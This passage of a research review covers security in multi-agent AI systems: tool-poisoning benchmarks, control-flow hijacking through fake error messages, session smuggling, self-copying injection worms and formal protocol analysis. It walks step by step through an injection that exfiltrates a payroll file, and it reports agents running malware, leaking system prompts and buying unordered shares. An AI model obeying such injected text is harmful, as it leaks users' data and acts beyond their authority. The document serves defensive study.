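Performance under attack (PUA) is the share of user tasks that the agent completes while under attack, and ASR is the attack success rate. The score is PUA × (1 − ASR). GPT-5 completed 84.33% of tasks, and 37.17% of attacks on it succeeded, so it scored 0.8433 × 0.6283, or about 53%, the best of the ten models. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed slightly more tasks, 86.37%, but 60.94% of attacks on it succeeded, so it scored about 34%.

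NRP is convenient for ranking models but a poor guide to whether one is safe to deploy. An agent that completed every task but failed to resist half of all attacks would score 50%, as would one that completed half its tasks and resisted every attack, although the first would put a company's payroll file at greater risk. Because NRP multiplies two averages, it also doesn't measure the share of runs in which the agent both completed its task and stayed safe.

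Unlike MSB, Shaikh and Montaruli varied the framework around the model. In July 2026, they tested the eleven frameworks, plus OpenAI's interface without a framework, on 18 models and 45 scenarios. Each agent had access to an honest server with tools for files and web requests, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that gave a clear result, averaged over all frameworks and models. None of the frameworks had a defence that its developers had built against tool poisoning, so this figure doesn't come from switching framework defences off.

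The 2,113 attacks counted as successful had quite different outcomes. In 255 of them, or 2.8% of all runs with a clear result, the model sent the secret to the researchers' server. In another 487, it contacted that server without sending the secret. In most of the rest, it either read a planted file or called a tool on the malicious server that only recorded the call. These runs are still worrying because a real attacker's tool could have done more with such a call, but they don't show that any secret left the machine.

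Nine of the twelve configurations had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The other three differed because of side effects of their design. Pydantic AI had a rate of 16.6% because it rejected duplicate names. AG2 had a rate of 4.6%, mainly because its component for running tool calls rarely completed the outgoing request. The highest rate was 34.4%, for smolagents, which presents tools to the model as Python code. Shaikh and Montaruli think this gets around safety training that relied on a more structured format. The choice of framework can also matter more for a particular model than these averages suggest. Across the nine similar configurations, the rate for Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 percentage points.

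Attacks written in plain language succeeded most reliably. Instructions hidden in invisible characters, which a human reviewer would miss, failed in all 209 runs.

### Are more capable models easier to attack?

Both MCPTox and MSB conclude that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable, because they are better at following instructions, including an attacker's. The best evidence comes from MCPTox, which tested the same Qwen3 models with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it acts. Reasoning raised the attack success rate at all four model sizes. For the smallest model, Qwen3-8b, the rate rose from 14.0% to 41.8%.

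The evidence about size is much weaker. With reasoning on, the rates for Qwen3 models of 8, 14, 32 and 235 billion parameters were 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6%, so they did not rise steadily with size. In MSB, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 was more vulnerable than the one with 30 billion. MSB's claim is better supported if capability means completing tasks. Across its ten models, task completion and attack success rose together, with a correlation of about 0.8 on the published figures. Part of this pattern may arise because an attack that depends on several correct tool calls will fail on an agent that can't make them. A stronger model won't necessarily be easier to attack. GPT-5 had the second-highest task completion but a below-average attack rate.

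Shaikh and Montaruli's results include several models from 2026, and there the general claim fails:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

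Anthropic's newer models were far more resistant than its older ones, while Mistral's newer model was about twice as vulnerable as its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely cause is how much each provider has invested in safety training. They did not measure that investment directly, but this explanation fits the figures better than capability does. They still warn that better instruction-following may make models more susceptible. Both ideas could be true, because skill at following instructions could increase the danger while training against injected instructions reduces it by more.

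The very low rates may understate the risk. The scenarios came from published techniques, so the newest models may have been trained on similar attacks, and an attacker who adapts to a particular model could succeed more often. Recognising an attack also doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model wrote that it was looking at a prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

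A model can also have a low attack success rate because it uses tools poorly, rather than because it is secure. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox but only 3.6% of the time in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. The scenarios and the definition of success differed. Shaikh and Montaruli also didn't measure how well each model used its tools without an attack, so DeepSeek-R1 may have been bad at using them. Comparing rates between benchmarks is therefore risky, even for a model with the same name.

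MCPTox, MSB and A2M tested no models from 2026. Shaikh and Montaruli did, but 26 of their 45 scenarios put the attack in a tool's description, and all 45 used a single user request. Their results therefore tell us little about how the newest models handle a tool whose name, description and results an attacker has optimised together, as in A2M. There is also no equivalent of MSB's tests of unneeded parameters for the newest models. GPT-5 supplied the extra information 98.75% of the time in those tests, although it almost never fell for a false error or an impersonated user.

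## How does an attack pass from one agent to another?

An agent that acts on another agent's report often can't tell which parts of it came from an outsider. In the invoice check, the invoice checker reads the supplier's text and may repeat the supplier's request as its own finding. The assistant then receives that request from a business partner over an authenticated connection, and nothing in the message shows who first wrote it.

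### Data and coordination metadata

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes between the data and the metadata that agents send each other. Data is the content of the task, such as the invoice's price of €62. Metadata is what an orchestrator uses to coordinate the work, including error messages, progress updates and reports on whether a step succeeded. False data can lead the orchestrator to a wrong answer, while false metadata can change which agent acts next and what it does.

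Triedman and colleagues call this second effect control-flow hijacking. Control flow is the order in which a program's steps run. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the possible branches in advance, but in a multi-agent system the orchestrator's model usually picks the next step after reading the latest reports. A useful orchestrator responds to an error by trying something else, so the attacker supplies an error and suggests what to try.

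Suppose that the supplier wants the furniture maker's payroll file, and that the assistant's model is good at ignoring commands in documents. The attack could go as follows:

1. The supplier adds a notice to the invoice, worded like routine processing information. According to the notice, nobody can validate the invoice without the customer's payroll file.
2. The assistant reads the invoice, treats the notice as part of the document, and sends the whole invoice to the invoice checker.
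3. The invoice checker's model has to work out what it needs for the validation, so it takes the notice as a fact about its task. It pauses the task, as A2A allows, and asks the assistant for the payroll file.
4. The assistant sees a paused task and a question from an agent that it chose itself. In the honest version, the invoice checker asked for the purchase order in exactly this way. The assistant opens the payroll file and sends it.
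5. The payroll data has now left the company. Further wording in the invoice could lead the invoice checker to include some of it in a lookup at a web address that the supplier controls.

Both agents have acted as confused deputies. The invoice checker passed the supplier's request to the assistant under its own authority, and the assistant then used its access to the manager's files. A2A records separately that a task is waiting for input, but it explains what input is needed in free text, written here by a model that has just read the supplier's invoice. The assistant also has no delegation record to trace the request back to the supplier.

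### From a web page to running code

Triedman and colleagues tested control-flow hijacking in March 2025 on three open-source frameworks: AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. In the main experiment, a user made an innocent request to read a web page. The page contained a false error message that led the agents to download and run a program that would have given the attacker control of the computer. The researchers varied the model, the error message and the user's wording, ran each combination ten times, and counted a success when the system tried to run the program.

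AutoGen offers several ways to decide which agent acts next. Round-Robin uses a fixed order, Selector lets a model choose, and Magentic-One does the same but also has the model keep a written record of the task's progress. The table gives the published averages across models. "Ordinary injection" refers to three templates from earlier research, and "direct request" means the user openly asked for the malicious action.

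| Framework and coordination | Malicious web page | Ordinary injection | Direct request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 64% | Not reported | 1% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 58% | 1% | 6% |
| CrewAI, default | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 45% | 0% | 50% |

Triedman and colleagues seem to have swapped AutoGen's averages for the web page and a malicious local file, so the three web-page averages are probably too low. The paper's rates for each model average 67%, 70% and 77% for the web page, which are the averages it lists for the local file. The local-file rates average 58%, 64% and 58%. Correcting the swap would change the range for the web page from 45% to 64% to a range of 45% to 77%.

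GPT-4o is the clearest example of how a model's refusals may not protect the system built on it. When a user asked outright for the malicious action, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never carried it out. Yet systems built on GPT-4o ran the program in 58% to 90% of runs after reading the web page. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings into the code. But those warnings stayed in the data, and the agent reported success in the metadata it sent to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code.

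The comparison with ordinary prompt injection is less clear. Triedman and colleagues present control-flow hijacking as a separate attack, but a false error that a model obeys is still a prompt injection. The near-zero success rates for ordinary injection come from three older templates, and a better-worded injection might have worked. False errors also worked on single agents in MCP Security Bench. Because the baselines didn't include a single agent with the same tools, the experiment can't show how much of the danger came from dividing the work between agents. It also used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 models, which are now several generations old.

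### Do models trust other agents more than people?

Triedman and colleagues blame the "blind trust" that agents place in each other's outputs. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that trust on 18 models available in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They attempted to make each model install malware in three ways. When a user gave the command directly, 17 of the 18 models ran the malware at least once. When the command was hidden in a document the agent retrieved, 15 did. When one agent read the document and passed the command to another agent with terminal access, all 18 did.

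A model counted as vulnerable if the malware ran even once across six prompts, each tried up to three times. That test is lenient, but the two-agent result doesn't depend on it, because the most effective prompt worked on all 18 models. The most effective prompt hidden in a document worked on 14. These figures come from the study's preprint, and a version also appeared in the ARES 2026 workshop proceedings.

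Lupinacci and colleagues argue that their design isolates mutual trust because they built the agents the same way for every route. But the agent with the terminal, unlike the others, existed solely to carry out instructions from calling agents, and it received the bare command. On the other two routes, the command was surrounded by manipulative wording, such as demands that the model act at once and disregard what it knew. A model that refused may have been reacting to that wording. To isolate trust, the researchers would have had to send the same bare command to the same agent twice, once from a person and once from another agent.

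Their own follow-up test on three models also counts against the trust explanation. They replaced the terminal with a tool that could only check a network connection, and attached the malicious command to the network address. All three models passed the command on when it came from a user or a document, but when it came from another agent, they extracted the address and dropped the rest. The attack worked again once the agent had a file-search program that could also launch other programs. The tool's capabilities seem to have mattered more than the source of the request.

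Neither of these 2025 experiments seems to have been replicated on models from 2026. The nearest evidence comes from TrustFork, a benchmark that Mao, Qian and colleagues published in September 2026 in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*. In each task, an orchestrator works with four subagents, one of which is given a harmful goal while the other three work for the user. The researchers tested eight models as orchestrators, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, and collected 27,826 valid runs.

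When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still acted on the risky advice 72.0% of the time on average. Under the agent software OpenCode, the rate was 48.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 100% for Kimi-K2.6. When the orchestrator could decide how many subagents to consult, 73.2% of tasks produced no contradicting evidence. Acting on risky advice didn't always end in harm. Kimi-K3 acted on contradicted advice 92.0% of the time but had the lowest harm score under OpenCode.

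The risk spread much less often when the orchestrator corrected its decision early. Among runs in which the orchestrator consulted all four subagents and received contradicting evidence, the risk spread in 13.4% of those where it corrected its decision before the first action and 56.5% of those where it did so later. In the invoice example, a warning from another agent would help only if it arrived before the payroll file was sent.

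Mao and colleagues also varied what the orchestrator was told about each subagent's identity. When they reversed the labels showing which subagents belonged to the orchestrator's own model family, the share of tasks in which it obtained the risky advice rose from 25.9% to 74.6%. The mix of models behind the labels seems to have changed as well, so the labels may not explain the whole increase. In a separate test with Minimax-M3, the researchers supplied proof that the labels were genuine. The harm score rose under all three kinds of agent software, although in one case only from 16.7 to 16.9. They attribute the rise to the proof making the label more persuasive without making the advice safer.

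Making every agent suspicious of every other has a drawback too. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) describes a "Trust-Vulnerability Paradox", in which greater trust between agents improves their success at tasks but also leads them to share too much and exceed their authority. An assistant that refused all of the invoice checker's questions would protect the payroll file but also withhold the purchase order.

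### A long conversation with a dishonest agent

So far, every company in the example except the supplier has run an honest agent. If the company behind the invoice checker were dishonest, its agent could choose each new message based on the assistant's last reply. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated such an attack in October 2025 and named it agent session smuggling. The remote agent slips extra requests into an open A2A conversation after the client's question and before the final answer.

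In Unit 42's demonstrations, a user asked a financial assistant for news about the AI market, and the assistant delegated the request to a malicious research assistant. In one version, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking clarification questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its conversation history, system instructions and tool definitions. In the other version, the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user hadn't ordered. Both times the research assistant also delivered the news summary, which is all the user would see in a typical chat window.

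Unit 42 says that this isn't a flaw in A2A itself, and that it hadn't seen the attack outside its own tests. The risk is lower when one administrator controls all the agents, because the attacker first has to get a victim to connect to a malicious agent. Unit 42's two demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but it gives no success rate. The share purchase also assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had.

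Unit 42 also claims that the attack exploits A2A in ways that aren't possible in MCP, because MCP servers generally keep no history and don't run models. Developers usually build MCP servers that way, but the protocol doesn't require it. A dishonest vendor could run a model behind the web reader and tailor each result to the assistant's previous calls. A2A still makes the attack easier, because its clients expect a remote agent to ask questions before it answers.

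### Injection that copies itself

An attack can also spread through self-propagating injection, which combines a harmful request with a request to copy the whole text into the agent's next messages, so each recipient becomes a new sender. The attacker doesn't need access to any connection between agents, because the affected agents forward the text themselves.

Triedman and colleagues summarise two early demonstrations. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi spread a self-copying prompt through a simulated company email system, where it extracted confidential data from one AI-assisted mailbox after another. How well it worked depended on the model and on how the assistants retrieved old emails. Lee and Tiwari's "prompt infection" attack spread between the agents of a single system and led systems based on GPT-4o to take harmful actions more than 80% of the time.

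This kind of attack can be lost as it spreads, because agents often paraphrase or summarise what they receive. If each agent passed the text on intact 90% of the time, it would survive five handovers only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Storing the attack in files avoids this problem. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack in which a message gets an agent to edit its own configuration file. The agent's software loads this file at the start of every session, and the model treats the contents as standing instructions. The agent then adds the attack to its messages to other agents. When those messages direct recipients to a web page or installable package that contains the attack, each recipient gets an almost perfect copy, however many agents came before it.

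*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) extends this to agents built on different production frameworks, without human action. It also reports that reading a file can be more dangerous than writing one. Conventional system integrity rules focus on who may change a file, but an agent that only reads a poisoned file has already taken the attacker's text into its context. Where the text appears in that context also affects whether the attack works.

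An infection stored in a file outlasts the session it arrived in, and standard tests would miss it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that covered attacks persisting across sessions.

### Chains, hubs and meshes

A system's topology is the pattern of communication between its agents. In a star, every message goes through a central hub, usually the orchestrator. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. In a mesh, the agents communicate directly with one another.

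The effect of topology on the spread of self-copying text can be expressed as a reproduction number, the average number of further agents that each affected agent affects. If an agent writes to three others and each has a 40% chance of being affected, the number is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and the text spreads. With two recipients it is 0.8, and the text tends to die out. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports values for unsupported claims of 0.86 in a ring of agents and 1.21 in a network where a few agents have most of the connections. An injected command could spread more slowly, because each agent has to both obey it and repeat it.

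In a small system, topology may make little difference. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted one error in each of six frameworks with three or four agents. The error's maximum spread was 100% in five of them (a chain, two stars and two meshes) and 89.2% in the sixth, another chain. But the error started in one agent's own standing instructions, which a model would probably give more weight than text from a web page. An error from a source with less weight might have revealed differences between the topologies.

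Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, found large differences, though in a test of malicious users and not of injected text. They gave harmful tasks to GPT-4o, either as a single agent or as four specialised agents in different topologies, and measured how many of the tasks were completed:

| Type of task | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
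| Using a web browser | 10.0% | 31.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| Writing code | 9.4% | 17.5% | 42.5% | 20.6% |
| Using a desktop computer | 4.5% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 13.6% |

Hagag and colleagues attribute these results to how much of the task each agent could see. In the browser star, the orchestrator split a harmful task into single clicks and page visits, which looked harmless to the agents that carried them out. In the mesh, every agent saw the whole task and could refuse it. The coding chain passed work from design to coding, review and testing, so a harmful request looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents. The desktop figures are weaker evidence because they come from only 44 tasks, and the gap between 4.5% and 15.9% is a difference of five tasks.

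A newer model, GPT-5.4, largely removed the problem in two of the three settings. It completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks under any division of work between agents, and none of the harmful coding tasks. It had presumably learned to recognise harm from a small part of a task. This ability may help less against injection, where the user's task is innocent and the attacker's request can look like a routine step.

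The risk from injection also depends on how far the agent that reads outside text is from the agent that can do damage. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) studies this distance in five topologies. Some agents read web content, another can execute actions, and an attack counts as successful only if the web content has its intended effect after passing through several agents. An attacker can also split an attack in two. In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a trigger phrase in a request does nothing until it reaches a compromised agent that holds a matching template. The topology affects the chance that the two meet, because a chain or a branching network involves more routing decisions than a star. A filter that inspected each part separately might flag neither.

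The furniture maker's system is a star with the most exposed agent at its hub. The assistant reads invoices and web pages and can also open the payroll file, so an attack doesn't have to cross to another agent. If the company gave the reading to a separate agent without access to files, the supplier's text would have to get past two models, but that might not stop the attack. Triedman and colleagues' AutoGen systems were arranged in roughly this way, with one agent to read the web and another to run code, and the false error still got through in most runs.

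## How can one security analysis cover both the protocol and the meaning of its messages?

Protocol analysts usually ask who can read, change or forge a message. The last two sections described tests of what a language model does after it reads one. The supplier who wants the payroll file relies on both wording that steers a model and a protocol that lets a paused task request any document. To cover both, an analysis has to describe the attacker, the protocol and the language model in the same terms.

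### What the attacker can do

Most formal analyses of protocols assume the attacker that Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described in 1983. This attacker controls the network and can read, block, alter, replay and invent messages, but can't break the cryptography. TLS, used correctly, protects a connection well against this attacker.

Dolev and Yao also let the attacker take part as a legitimate user, so their model can include an authenticated but dishonest supplier. But it doesn't include any effect of the supplier's words, because the honest participants follow fixed rules and treat a document only as a value to store or forward. The model therefore treats an invoice containing a request for the payroll file as no more dangerous than one without it.

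In AgentRFC, Zheng and Zhang give the Dolev–Yao attacker three more powers:

- *Injecting instructions.* Text in a tool's output can change what the agent does next.
- *Inflating capabilities.* The attacker can forge or exaggerate a tool definition or Agent Card to gain access that it shouldn't have.
- *Widening authority through delegation.* An agent that receives a permission can pass on more than it was entitled to.

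*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps these powers in a larger framework called AgentThread, where injected instructions can also arrive through web pages and messages from other agents.

A2ABreak, Lotfi and colleagues' framework for analysing A2A, assumes a much weaker attacker. Their compliant adversary is authenticated, follows every requirement and recommendation in the specification, and switches on every optional safeguard, including signed Agent Cards. It can act as the client, the remote agent or an intermediary, and can exploit only what the specification leaves undefined. Developers therefore can't dismiss a finding as a failure to follow the specification.

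Assuming a weaker attacker also narrows the analysis. A2ABreak looks for missing rules, such as one for who owns a conversation, and Lotfi and colleagues leave to future work how prompt injection affects delegation. Of the two approaches, only the one behind AgentRFC and AgentThread treats text itself as an attack.

### States, invariants and counterexamples

Both approaches turn a protocol into a state machine. A state is everything the analysis tracks at one moment, such as which tasks are open and which agent holds which permission. A transition is a step from one state to another, and it may have a guard, a condition that must be true for the step to happen. For example, an A2A task moves from "working" to "input required" when the remote agent asks a question.

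An invariant is a statement that must be true in every state the system can reach. A model checker is a program that tests this. It starts from the initial state, tries every possible transition, then every transition from each resulting state, and so on. If it reaches a state where the invariant is false, it prints the steps that led there, which form a counterexample. (The "model" in "model checker" is the formal description of the system, not a language model.)

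Zheng and colleagues write their formal models in TLA+, a specification language, and search them with its model checker, TLC. One of their invariants for MCP requires that the credentials for a session are revoked when the session closes. TLC found a counterexample in which a session opened and closed but its credential stayed valid, without any action by an attacker. (MCP has since removed sessions.)

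Their formal models separate protocol, environment and adversary steps so that a reader can see what a counterexample depends on. Protocol steps are those the specification allows. Environment steps are non-malicious events, such as an expired login. Adversary steps use one of the attacker's powers.

### A worked example: delegating only what you hold

One useful invariant for a delegation chain is that an agent may delegate only authority it holds. Let H(x) be the set of permissions that agent x holds, and D(x, y) the set that x has delegated to y. For every pair of different agents, the rule is:

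D(x, y) ⊆ H(x)

Suppose the invoice checker now passes tax-number lookups to a third agent, the register agent. There are two permissions, one to read invoices and one to read payroll. The assistant starts with both, and the other agents start with neither. Any agent that has joined the task can delegate. As in A2A, no rule limits which permissions it can name in a delegation, and the recipient gains all the permissions named.

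| Step | What happens | Assistant holds | Invoice checker holds | Register agent holds | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The manager starts the task | Invoices, payroll | Nothing | Nothing | True |
| 1 | The assistant delegates "invoices" to the invoice checker | Invoices, payroll | Invoices | Nothing | True |
| 2 | The invoice checker delegates "invoices" and "payroll" to the register agent | Invoices, payroll | Invoices | Invoices, payroll | False |

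At step 2, the invoice checker delegates {invoices, payroll} but holds only {invoices}, which breaks the rule. A model checker would establish that no shorter violation exists. The assistant can choose between two recipients and three sets of permissions (invoices, payroll or both), so it has six possible first steps. None breaks the rule, because the assistant holds both permissions. Each first step leads to 12 possible second steps, and the search finds the violation among these.

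The obvious fix is a guard that allows a delegation only if the sender holds every permission being delegated. Delegation then can't break the rule, because it adds permissions and never removes any. This argument holds for any number of agents, while the model checker would have tested only three. But if permissions can expire, the rule fails again after two steps. The assistant delegates a permission to the invoice checker, and then the assistant's copy expires while the invoice checker's remains.

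The rule must hold in every state, not just the last. Without the guard, the register agent could take a third step and delegate "payroll" back to the invoice checker. Every agent would then hold everything it had delegated, so a check of only the final state would find nothing wrong.

Zheng and Zhang address this by comparing each delegation with the sender's original permissions, which later steps presumably can't enlarge. Taken literally, their invariant would also flag an invoice checker that passed on only the invoice permission the assistant had given it. A company that wants to allow this kind of delegation would need a different invariant.

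The counterexample doesn't show that the payroll file would leak. The file would leak only if the assistant accepted the register agent's claim to the permission and sent it.

### How to represent a language model that has read untrusted text

The invoice checker might delegate the payroll permission because its language model had read the supplier's notice, but the table doesn't include that cause. A formal model can't contain an entire language model, but it can use pessimistic assumptions about the agent's behavior instead. It can assume that the agent makes only the calls that the user's request needs until it reads untrusted text, and that it could then make any call its permissions allow.

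With this substitute, the attack on the payroll file takes three steps. The assistant reads the invoice, which marks its context as untrusted. It then opens the payroll file and sends the contents to the invoice checker, and it has permission to do both. This breaks the invariant that payroll data leaves the company only when the manager asks for it. The analyst can find this violation without examining the wording of the invoice.

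Zheng and colleagues also represent what text can do to the protocol without representing how a language model works inside. For example, they record that the step in which a host reads a local file depends on the language model's context as well as on the available tools, which connects the text the agent has read to its later action.

Under this worst-case assumption, the result doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. If the agent can't reach a bad state even when its language model makes the worst permitted choice, cleverer wording won't help the attacker. This guarantee applies to the formal model, and it extends to a running agent only if software enforces the same limits.

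The substitute leaves out how likely each choice is, so it treats Claude Fable 5 and Amazon Nova Pro alike, although Claude Fable 5 resisted almost all of Shaikh and Montaruli's attacks and Amazon Nova Pro resisted only about half. It also misses harm that needs no unusual call. If the supplier's text persuaded the assistant that €62 was the right price, the assistant could make the same calls as in the honest version and still give the manager a false answer.

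A pessimistic analysis can also make a legitimate task look unsafe. A rule against sending any document after reading untrusted text would stop the attack, but it would also block the purchase order that the invoice checker needs.

### From a specification to a formal model

An analyst still has to extract the states and transitions from a specification written in prose. A2ABreak uses a language model to read the A2A specification in two passes. The first collects definitions, such as the states a task can be in. The second collects only sentences that state rules, using words such as "must", "should" or "may". Separating the passes makes the language model less likely to mistake a field's definition for a rule about behaviour.

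A2ABreak then merges the results and checks each statement against the specification, which leaves 929 statements. Only 283 describe states or transitions. The others describe, for example, which fields a message must contain. A2ABreak uses those 283 to build a state machine for each of A2A's six stages, then joins the six machines and removes duplicates. The first version had 245 transitions, and the final one has 76 transitions between 37 states. People review the output between the main stages of the process.

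The speed of this method matters because agent protocols change often. Lotfi and colleagues report that one complete run cost $40.97 in language-model fees, while earlier work they cite on mobile-network protocols needed about 2,800 hours of expert annotation.

For AgentThread, a person first collects a wider set of sources: specifications, data schemas, examples and the code of software development kits (SDKs). If sources conflict, the specification normally takes precedence over the code, and the framework records any conflict this ranking doesn't settle. Software then helps extract clauses from the sources. The record for each clause includes its source, whom it binds and how strong it is ("must", "should", "may" or not specified). The framework rejects a record if its source text doesn't appear in the document. A compiler turns the accepted records into TLA+, and if a clause has two possible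 readings, TLC explores both.

The resulting descriptions of A2A differ greatly in size:

| | A2ABreak | AgentThread |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Obeys every rule | Dolev–Yao attacker with three added powers |
| Protocols covered | A2A | MCP, A2A, ANP, ACP and Agent Client Protocol |
| Items extracted for A2A | 929 statements | 17 clauses |
| Transitions recorded for A2A | 76 | 6 |
| How it searches for flaws | A language model examines the state machine | A model checker explores all states within set limits |
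| How it confirms them | Automated checks, then review by three of the authors | Replay on real software, or inspection of its code |

A2ABreak describes A2A in more detail than AgentThread does, but searches for flaws less rigorously. AgentThread searches its formal model exhaustively, but can't reveal flaws in the parts of A2A that the model leaves out.

Lotfi and colleagues tested A2ABreak's extraction on PSMBench, a benchmark of 14 protocols with human-validated state machines. With a language model judging whether differently worded labels meant the same thing, the extraction recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions. It produced 804 transitions in total, and they attribute the surplus to behaviour that the specifications define but the benchmark's simpler diagrams omit. That may be right, but the analysis could still report an impossible attack if a transition was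 invented, or miss a real one if a transition was left out.

### From a formal model to a confirmed flaw

In A2ABreak's search, a language model looks for suspicious patterns, such as a sensitive step with no authorization guard. It must then supply a sequence of steps that a compliant party could take, a security goal from the specification that the sequence violates, and the mechanism whose absence allows the violation. Further checks confirm that the sequence exists in the state machine, that every step is possible under full compliance, that no rule prevents the sequence, and that the missing mechanism isn't defined elsewhere in the specification.

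Five runs produced 17 different candidates. The automated checks correctly rejected one and accepted the other 16. Three of the authors reviewed those 16, confirmed 11, found one duplicate and rejected four because existing rules already prevented the attack. The automated checks had therefore caught only one of the five false candidates, so the human review was essential. It took at most about 15 person-minutes per finding.

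AgentThread uses TLC to test each invariant separately, so that one failure doesn't hide another. If a counterexample involves steps that real software can carry out, a hand-written adapter translates them into calls to the SDK. AgentThread runs those calls and checks the invariant after each one. If it can't run the sequence, it inspects the code for the protective mechanism. Zheng and colleagues report the two kinds of evidence separately, because missing code doesn't prove that an attack works. They ran 80 implementation tests.

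They also label each failed check by what the specification requires:

- *Mandated.* The specification uses "must", so software that fails the check breaks the standard.
- *Recommended.* The specification uses "should" or gives advice, so a failure means that the software ignores a recommendation.
- *Hardening.* The specification doesn't address the matter, and the researchers think it should.
- *Completeness.* A whole area is missing or barely defined.

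MCP, for example, mandates that servers sanitize tool outputs, but the official SDK passed on five injected texts unchanged. The rule arguably binds people who build servers with the SDK rather than the SDK itself, but three official reference servers also passed on every injection pattern they were tested with. It isn't obvious, though, what sanitizing natural language would involve.

The delegation example is labeled "hardening" because A2A doesn't limit the scope of delegation, so its maintainers would be asked for a new rule rather than a bug fix. TLC found a trace much like the one in the table above.

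Another set of labels covers errors in the analysis. A counterexample may come from an unsupported assumption in the formal model or from ambiguous text. These labels let the researchers set such cases aside without counting them as protocol flaws.

### How far to trust the results

A2ABreak's reported precision of 73.3% is the share of its findings that proved real, excluding the duplicate: 11 of 15. Recall is the share of all real flaws that a method finds, and the F1 score combines the two:

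F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A precision of 73.3% and an F1 of 84.6% imply a recall of 100%. This recall covers only the candidate flaws A2ABreak itself proposed, and means that the automated checks rejected none of the real ones. Its recall across all of A2A's flaws is unknown because nobody has a complete list of them.

Lotfi and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without a state machine and asked it to find attacks. It proposed nine in two runs, but none passed the same checks, mostly because existing rules already prevented them. They conclude that the state machine is essential. The result supports this conclusion, but it comes from one language model and only two runs, compared with five for A2ABreak. The checks also included reconstructing each attack in A2ABreak's own state machine.

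Three of the 11 flaws have stronger support because the researchers built a separate formal model for each, in TLA+ or Alloy, another modelling language. Each model produced a counterexample despite A2A's existing protections, and adding the proposed mechanism restored the invariant. The other eight flaws depend on the researchers' review.

AgentThread has the opposite weakness. Its counterexamples are precise, but TLC searches only small systems. For A2A, the limits are four agents, three capabilities, eight messages and 12 operations. Zheng and colleagues argue that larger systems mostly repeat the same patterns. This argument is a good defence of the flaws they found, since a flaw in a small system also exists in a larger one that contains it. But it gives little support to the checks that passed, because a flaw that needs a chain of five agents can't appear in a system of four.

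The researchers considered 11 security properties for each of five protocols, or 55 combinations. Of these, 35 failed, 10 passed and 10 didn't apply or weren't checked. The researchers chose the properties themselves, so the number of failures is a weak basis for comparing protocols with different purposes.

The number of failures confirmed in real software is also unclear. The paper's main matrix gives 12, but its summary of the software tests lists at least seven more as confirmed, all for ANP and the Agent Client Protocol.

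### Threat lists and risk ratings

Many security teams use a less formal method called threat modelling, in which experts go through a system part by part and list what could go wrong. MAESTRO, a threat modelling framework for agents, divides a system into seven layers: the language models, their data, agent frameworks, infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents. *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025) places A2A mainly in the agent frameworks layer. It rates the risk of each threat and suggests defences.

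A list like this can be broader than a formal model. Huang and Habler include an attacker who copies a proprietary language model by sending it many queries, and another who deletes log entries to hide an attack. Neither A2ABreak nor AgentThread searches for these.

But a list doesn't show whether a defence works against the threat it's paired with. Huang and Habler recommend digital signatures, input validation and content filtering to stop malicious content in A2A messages. Signatures alone wouldn't stop the supplier's signed invoice. An analyst could add signatures to a formal model, rerun the search and see that the attack on the payroll file is still possible.

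*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) rates 12 risks in MCP, A2A, ANP and Agora, a protocol whose agents negotiate their own message formats. Four risks concern setup, four operation and four updates. Each risk's score is its likelihood multiplied by its impact, both rated from 1 to 3. A score of 1 or 2 is low risk, 3 or 4 medium, and 6 or 9 high. The researchers judge MCP's overall risk to be high during operation and updates, and A2A's to be moderate during operation.

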